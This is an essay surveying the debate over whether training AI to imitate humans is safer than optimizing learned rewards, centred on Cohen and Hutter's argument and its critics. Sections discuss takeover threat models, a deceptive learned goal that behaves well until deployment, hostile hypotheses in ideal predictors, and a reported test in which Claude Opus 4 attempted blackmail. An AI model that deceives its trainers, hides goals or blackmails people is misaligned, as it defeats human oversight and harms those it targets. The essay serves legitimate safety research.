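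Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) makes a related argument against dismissing language models as "just" next-token predictors. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, a model trained to predict the next token need not work by thinking about which token comes next. Alexander describes research at Anthropic into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a coiled curve in six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating such curves. This method would be hard to guess from the training objective. But Alexander thinks that brains use equally strange methods at a low level, and that such methods therefore aren't evidence that a model's thinking is alien.

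### The predictor and its characters

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as *simulators*, whose output doesn't necessarily show their full ability. In this analogy, the model is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like the objects that obey those laws. A character's wrong answer doesn't show what the model could do with another prompt, just as a student's failed exam isn't the fault of physics. Maia-2 is a simple example, since the same network predicts weak or strong chess moves depending on the ratings it receives.

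janus agrees with Yudkowsky that the best demonstrator is not the limit of what a model can learn. But Yudkowsky's essay also denies that GPTs are simulators, because he expects the hardest part of prediction to be working out exactly who is writing, with playing the character the easier part. The two views would lead to different expectations about where a model's intelligence lies. If Yudkowsky is right, much of it goes into inferences about the writer that no character ever voices.

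*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) explains why such ability might stay hidden. Suppose a model had found a way to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend, and a user typed "The solution to alignment is:". Because nobody has solved this problem and people often write that it is unsolved, the correct solution would be a very unlikely continuation, and writing it would be a prediction error. Claiming in the prompt that the text comes from a 2050 textbook doesn't help much, because on today's internet such a line most likely comes from fiction, a forum or a discussion of prompting. To make the true answer likely, the user might have to supply almost enough information to derive it.

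Fine-tuning a model to answer questions changes which writer it predicts, but the new writer also doesn't know everything. The model that learned to say "I don't know" as often as its less knowledgeable demonstrators had the same problem. A model could therefore have abilities that its ordinary answers don't reveal, which is one reason people disagree about whether imitation is safe.

Rewards can bring out some of a model's hidden knowledge. For example, reinforcement learning apparently helped Llama-3.1 recall facts it had already learned. But people had written those facts down, so this is no evidence that pretrained models also contain knowledge that nobody has discovered.

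## Is imitating humans a safer aim than optimizing inferred values?

A hidden ability does harm only if the system has a reason to use it harmfully. In *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter argued that imitation training gives a system no such reason. They claim only that even very advanced systems, if trained purely to imitate people, would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. So a system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one.

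The argument is better evidence against extinction than against tyranny. Nobody has taken over the world, but nobody has had the means to, so history is weak evidence of what people would do with them, and some would surely try. Letting humanity die, however, would kill the ruler's own family and friends and leave nobody to rule.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives a narrower reason to prefer imitation. An imitator doesn't deliberately produce actions that its demonstrator would never take, whereas a reward maximizer may find creative and harmful ways to score well. This reason applies even if people aren't good, provided the system doesn't search for actions beyond those people take.

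Imitation may also require less of its designers than value learning does. A value learner needs an accurate picture of what someone wants and must also be built to pursue it. A faithful imitator needs only the accurate picture, because the person's values already shape the behavior it copies. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), the AI safety researcher Cole Wyeth suspects that any system that is smarter than a person and reliably serves them would have to contain something close to a full simulation of that person anyway.

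Real imitators make mistakes, but ordinary mistakes are unlikely to add up to a takeover. Suppose a takeover needs 50 skilled steps that no person would take, and an imitator takes each one by accident 1 percent of the time. If the accidents are independent, the chance of all 50 is 1 in 10^100. The danger comes from errors with a common cause that makes them all favor a takeover. Cohen and Hutter's opponents have proposed several such causes.

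### A planner without human limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitating people could be dangerous because people plan. A flexible model that copies human decisions should learn something close to the planning process behind them, but not an exact copy, and even a small difference could make the model unsafe. For example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit.

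Suppose the person steering the delivery robot looks 20 steps ahead, and every recorded run ends within 20 steps. Planners with and without this limit would act identically on every run. Writing down the number 20 takes a little over four bits, so a learner that halves a planner's weight for each extra bit starts by giving the unlimited planner about 20 times as much weight as the limited one.

Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the claim that "do this optimally" is a simpler rule than "do this as a human would". They reply that a predictor must fit all its data, most of which shows people planning imperfectly. A rule that imitates people in most situations and plans optimally in a few would be cumbersome. No one in the data ever took over the world to guarantee a result, so even very thorough human work is very different from fully optimal planning.

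A large and varied record of human decisions works well for telling a limited planner from an unlimited one. Even if the unlimited planner is considered 20 times as likely at the start, five decisions that are each twice as likely under the limited planner are enough to outweigh that difference. The record works less well if it never shows the human limit. It contains few cases in which someone could have seized vast resources and chose not to, so the disagreement is about how much ordinary behavior reveals about extraordinary opportunities. Krueger was himself quite uncertain, and allowed that errors in copying the planner might be harmless.

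Cohen has made a similar argument. In the courier example, the rule "drive carefully until it first snows, then maximize the reward" kept about a millionth of the weight of the honest rule. A pure imitator would act on it about once in a million first snowfalls, while a reinforcement learner can deliberately choose to follow it. Cohen and colleagues can therefore distrust an imitator as an anchor without contradicting Cohen and Hutter, who trust one that acts alone.

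### Goals inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter trace another argument to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. Good prediction requires choices about what to attend to and what to compute next. Those choices serve the goal of accuracy, and almost any goal is easier to reach with control over the world's resources, so some part of the predictor might try to gain that control.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the part that directs attention has only ever affected the computation leading to the next prediction. Two accounts of its actions fit that experience. In the simpler one, its choices change only the computation. In the other, they also change a physical computer and, through it, the rest of the world. The second account has to specify how this happens with no observations of it, so a learner that favors simple explanations has little reason to adopt it. Knowing a great deal about Earth doesn't fill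 the gap, since a learner can know what a computer does without knowing what would happen if it did something else.

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan has no effect until something carries it out. To predict which emails a manufacturer will send, a model might work out which ones she should send, but that gives no part of the model a reason to send them for its own purposes.

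The safety of imitation depends a lot on how the model is trained. When a model learns from a fixed human text, its predictions do not change the next word, so it cannot become more accurate by influencing the world. But if its outputs affect the data it is later graded on, such influence can improve its accuracy. For instance, a widely read forecast of a bank run may help cause one.

Wyeth accepts Yudkowsky's view that predicting a person can be harder than simulating one, and that a very capable optimizer might therefore arise inside an imitator. He thinks it is unclear whether such an optimizer would have long-term goals beyond prediction. He also notes that the extra difficulty disappears if what the imitator can see fully determines the person's next action. He suggests giving the imitator recordings from the person's brain and making them increasingly out of date as training goes on,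 so that it has to predict decisions instead of reading them from the recordings.

### Hostile hypotheses

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, some short programs describe whole universes in which intelligent life could evolve. Beings there might want to influence other universes. They could produce output that matches the predictor's data until the predictor relies on it, then change the output at a decisive moment.

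Cohen and Hutter object that this hypothesis is needlessly long. It describes beings who choose an important world and then copy data from it, but a shorter program would choose an important world directly. If leaving out the beings saves 30 bits, the hostile program has about a billionth of the shorter one's weight. The beings also have no advantage in locating the data, since they have to pick out the right place in the right world just as an honest hypothesis does.

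The debate has changed since 2016. In a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano called his original post unclear and retold it as a story. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different difficulty. No program can compute the ideal predictor, so beings inside a program could not strictly simulate anyone who used it.

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument and now partly accepts it. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he explains that the ideal predictor doesn't assume it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it starts out treating data from a robot's camera as no likelier than data from the inside of a star. Beings who care only about influencing decision makers would select such cameras, which makes their hypothesis simpler than it first appears. He still guesses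 that the problem doesn't arise in practice, because the beings' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly quickly and hold enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about universes they can never visit.

The remaining dispute is over whether one description is a few bits longer than another, which nobody can calculate. A neural network also doesn't weigh every possible program. Of the proposed causes, this one is the least connected to systems anyone can build.

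### A goal that waits

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a model that acquires a goal of its own during training and understands that training will change it if it misbehaves. It behaves well until training ends, then pursues its goal. Cohen and Hutter consider a version in which the model imitates people perfectly during training. No test of its ordinary behavior would distinguish it from a model that only imitates people.

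They point out that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, and make two further objections. One resembles their reply to Yudkowsky. The hidden part would wait for deployment only if it expected to survive the next adjustment to the network, but it doesn't need beliefs about anything after the current answer in order to predict.

The other objection is that training should erode such a part and reuse its weights to improve predictions. To imitate humans convincingly, the network must contain machinery that predicts human behavior, and during training the hidden part's only useful job is to let that machinery's output through. Cohen and Hutter point out that this job takes no intelligence. They don't consider the argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built and gets more complicated when the same weights serve both purposes.

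Their reply may overstate how quickly training wears down the hidden part. Suppose the hidden part controls a gate with value 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where 1 means full approval. At z = 0 the gate's slope is 0.25, but at z = 10 it is 0.000045, so training pushes on the gate about 5,500 times less. A part that always approves could survive for a long time because it makes no difference. In experiments on emergent misalignment, bad behavior seemed to disappear after training on harmless data but returned when prompts resembled the original bad data, which shows that conditional behavior can persist in this way. But the researchers induced the bad behavior themselves, so the experiments don't show that imitating ordinary people produces a hidden goal, which is the least supported step in Hubinger and colleagues' argument.

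### How good does the imitation have to be?

All of Cohen and Hutter's replies assume that an advanced imitator imitates well. Suppose the best possible judge, shown a single run by either the person or the imitator, could tell which it was only 50.5 percent of the time. Even with so close a copy, the probability of an event could differ between the two by one percentage point, so the imitator might have a 1 percent chance of doing something the person would never do. A close match on average therefore doesn't rule out rare disasters, particularly if a system makes millions of runs.

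The imitators in earlier sections did much worse than this in new situations. Robot arms trained by behavioral cloning reached for where an object used to be, and cars trained the same way hit parked vehicles. These were clumsy mistakes, which fits the view that errors don't combine into plans. But the systems were fairly weak, so their failures are poor evidence about an imitator that could carry out a plan over weeks.

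Wyeth supports imitation as a goal but suspects that imitation by very large neural networks is not safe by default. He wants to train from scratch instead of starting from a huge pretrained model, so that the result won't be much smarter than the person if something goes wrong. Even perfect imitation has limits as a safeguard. Wyeth gives the example of running a copy of someone 10,000 times faster than everything around it, which might drive the copy insane. It would still be an accurate copy, because the person would have gone insane under the same conditions.

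### Copying dangerous people

A model that learns from everyone also learns from people who do terrible things. Suppose one writer in a million would use an opportunity for mass harm. A model that in effect draws a new writer to imitate for each of a billion conversations would draw such a person about 1,000 times. Most of those conversations would offer no opportunity, but some users would deliberately create one. Imitating a single trusted person avoids drawing such people, but every copy then shares that person's weaknesses.

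Cohen and Hutter discuss one version of this worry, from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen in which a model comes to predict its own actions as if they were those of a fictional superintelligence. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to conquer the world, so a faithful continuation would not contain a plan that works. This is a good answer about conquest, but it doesn't address blackmail, which any novelist can describe in working detail and which Claude Opus 4 attempted in Anthropic's test.

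Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid human-like agency. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. It could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by detecting dangerous actions. Cohen co-wrote both this paper and the defense of imitation. The two are consistent, because human-like agents could cause a catastrophe that falls short of extinction.

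### Is a safe imitator useful enough?

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind preferred learned rewards partly because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it copies. Voting among demonstrators and combining specialists can improve on this somewhat, but neither is likely to match a system that searches freely for whatever works. Companies will build other kinds of systems if safe imitators are much less useful.

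*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers a way around the ceiling. A user asks a predictor what people would write under chosen conditions, such as after ten more years of research on a problem. But the predictor may treat an AI as the more likely writer. Suppose AI systems write 1 percent of papers on some subject, and one in 100 of their papers is brilliant, compared with one in 100,000 papers by people. Asking for a brilliant paper then raises the probability that the writer is an AI from 1 percent to 91 percent, and nobody knows what goals the predictor would attribute to that AI.

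Christiano's proposal, *amplification*, changes the demonstrator. A system first learns to imitate a person who works alone for an hour. The person then answers harder questions with ten copies of that system as assistants, and a new system learns to imitate the person together with the assistants. In each later round, the assistants are copies of the newest system.

| Rounds of amplification | Hours of human-like work per answer | Chance that every part is faithful |
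|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 11 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 111 | 89.5% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 32.9% |

The last column assumes that each hour of imitated work has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. A good arrangement could catch many of these errors, but a hostile error might need to get through only once. Christiano makes this point in the discussion of Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), where he estimates that with N imitated people, the permitted increase in risk per person may have to shrink to 1/N. He also doubts that the ideal version, with perfect imitations at every level, would reliably do what people want. Well-meaning assistants can still produce a bad answer together when each sees only a small piece of the problem.

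A simpler option is to give one imitated person more time. A copy that runs 100 times as fast as the original does a year's thinking in under four days. Wyeth likes this idea but expects it to need far more computation than reinforcement learning on a large model would to reach the same ability. He therefore thinks it would work best if governments or companies paused the more dangerous methods.

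### Can an imitator learn for months?

Extra time is valuable to people because they learn. In a 2025 exchange with Wyeth, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitators can't copy this learning. He considered a model trained on records of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, as it improved from a beginner to a grandmaster rating of 2500. Byrnes was sure that the model could not continue the improvement to 3500 with its weights frozen. Wyeth answered that a future imitator could reach 3500 if it had the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

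Byrnes made the case at greater length in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), using the example of a language model whose training data contains no linear algebra but whose prompt contains a textbook on the subject. The model gets a limited number of processing steps for each new token, one per layer. The idea of an eigenvector depends on matrix multiplication, which depends on matrices, so the model has to build all these ideas within those steps and then build them again for the next token. By contrast, a student who spends months on the same book changes her brain as she learns, so her early notes eventually become easy to read.

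Other researchers replied under the post that a model can write explanations for itself, which carry results from its last layers back to its first. Byrnes objects that such notes only amount to more textbook material. In a small experiment, one commenter trained a recurrent network to imitate a strategy for slot machines over 50 plays, and it kept learning successfully up to play 100. This shows that a network can imitate a simple learning rule for longer than it was trained to, but that is much simpler than learning a new branch of mathematics. Nobody in the discussion had run the linear algebra test.

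How an imitator keeps learning affects its safety as well as its usefulness. If developers add a separate method that keeps changing the weights, the result is no longer a pure imitator. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man player that starts by copying people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind if it keeps learning from the score. Wyeth plans to use imitation for the whole process, so that the system learns over months as the person it imitates would. He admits that current methods are not faithful enough to do this.

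### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduces the cautious imitator mentioned earlier as an anchor. The imitator uses the lowest plausible probability for each action and otherwise asks the person. It weights each model of the person by its starting weight and how well it has predicted the person so far, then ranks the models by weight. A model counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the total weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models, so the imitator asks more questions.

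The researchers' example is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each choice consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the agent varies them at random to suit each client. The imitator starts with 531,441 models of the agent. In one case, the agent's true probability of choosing a combination was 0.22, but one plausible model gave 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11. The imitator asked the agent about 490 times on average over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client request. No client noticed a difference and quit in any of the 20 runs.

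A short calculation shows where the safety comes from. Let p(a) be the person's probability of an action and θ the chance that the imitator asks. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator picks the action itself with probability at most p(a), and the person picks it with probability θ · p(a), so

P(a) ≤ (1 + θ) · p(a)

These factors multiply over a run. A robot that asks 10 percent of the time at each of 20 corners can make a disastrous route at most 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as likely as the person would. As the robot asks less often, the later factors approach 1. Unlike bounds from earlier theory, this one doesn't require a world that resets after mistakes, so it applies to a car that can crash only once.

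The correct model stays among the plausible ones for the imitator's whole life with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight it started with. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that is 99.9 percent. The guarantee also depends on three assumptions:

- The set of models includes one that matches the person exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often unrealistic.
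- Someone can estimate w well enough to choose α.
- The person and the world respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The proven limit on questions is also extremely loose. It applies to the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, and for the travel agent it is about 2 × 10^50. The theorem guarantees that questions eventually become rare, but only the experiment gives reason to expect this within a useful time.

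Christiano objected that hostile models could force a huge number of questions. If N models take turns disagreeing with the rest at critical moments, the imitator may have to ask N times, and the correct model of a person might start with a weight below 2^(−10^14). Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, sketched an improvement for imitating people who always act the same way in the same situation. Suppose hostile models have a combined weight of at most ε, and the correct one has at least δ. With two possible actions, the imitator can then act without asking whenever the models that predict one action outweigh those that predict the other by more than ε, because hostile models alone could not produce that lead. Otherwise, it asks if both actions still have support, which happens about log(1/ε) + ε/δ times. With ε at one in a million and δ at one in a billion, that is about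 1,000 questions instead of a billion. Christiano agreed that this works in theory but thought ε/δ could be 2^100 or more. Cohen considers the worst case very unrealistic, because most wrong models would make an early mistake and drop out.

Even a workable version would need a safe way to wait for help. Christiano asks what happens if many such systems reach an unfamiliar situation together and all stop at once.

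### Models that are partly imitators

Today's leading language models begin as imitators and then go through reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover them. They acknowledge this limit for reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious threat to human survival. Several of their replies also fail once a model is trained on rewards. A model rewarded for finishing a long programming task learns from all the steps it took. Changing the world at one step can raise its reward at a later one, which gives it a use for the beliefs that a pure predictor doesn't need.

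Christiano's reason for trusting imitation weakens more gradually, since a small amount of reinforcement learning searches only a little way beyond human behavior. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes agrees that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning and that the generally good behavior of current models is some reason for comfort. He adds that many of the reasons for that comfort apply less and less over time. The shift is hard to measure. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of DeepSeek-V3's computation and seems to use more in later models, but even a small share can change which of its abilities a model uses, and for what.

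Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without placing heavy burdens on imitators. They give no rule for a system trained first as one and then as the other.
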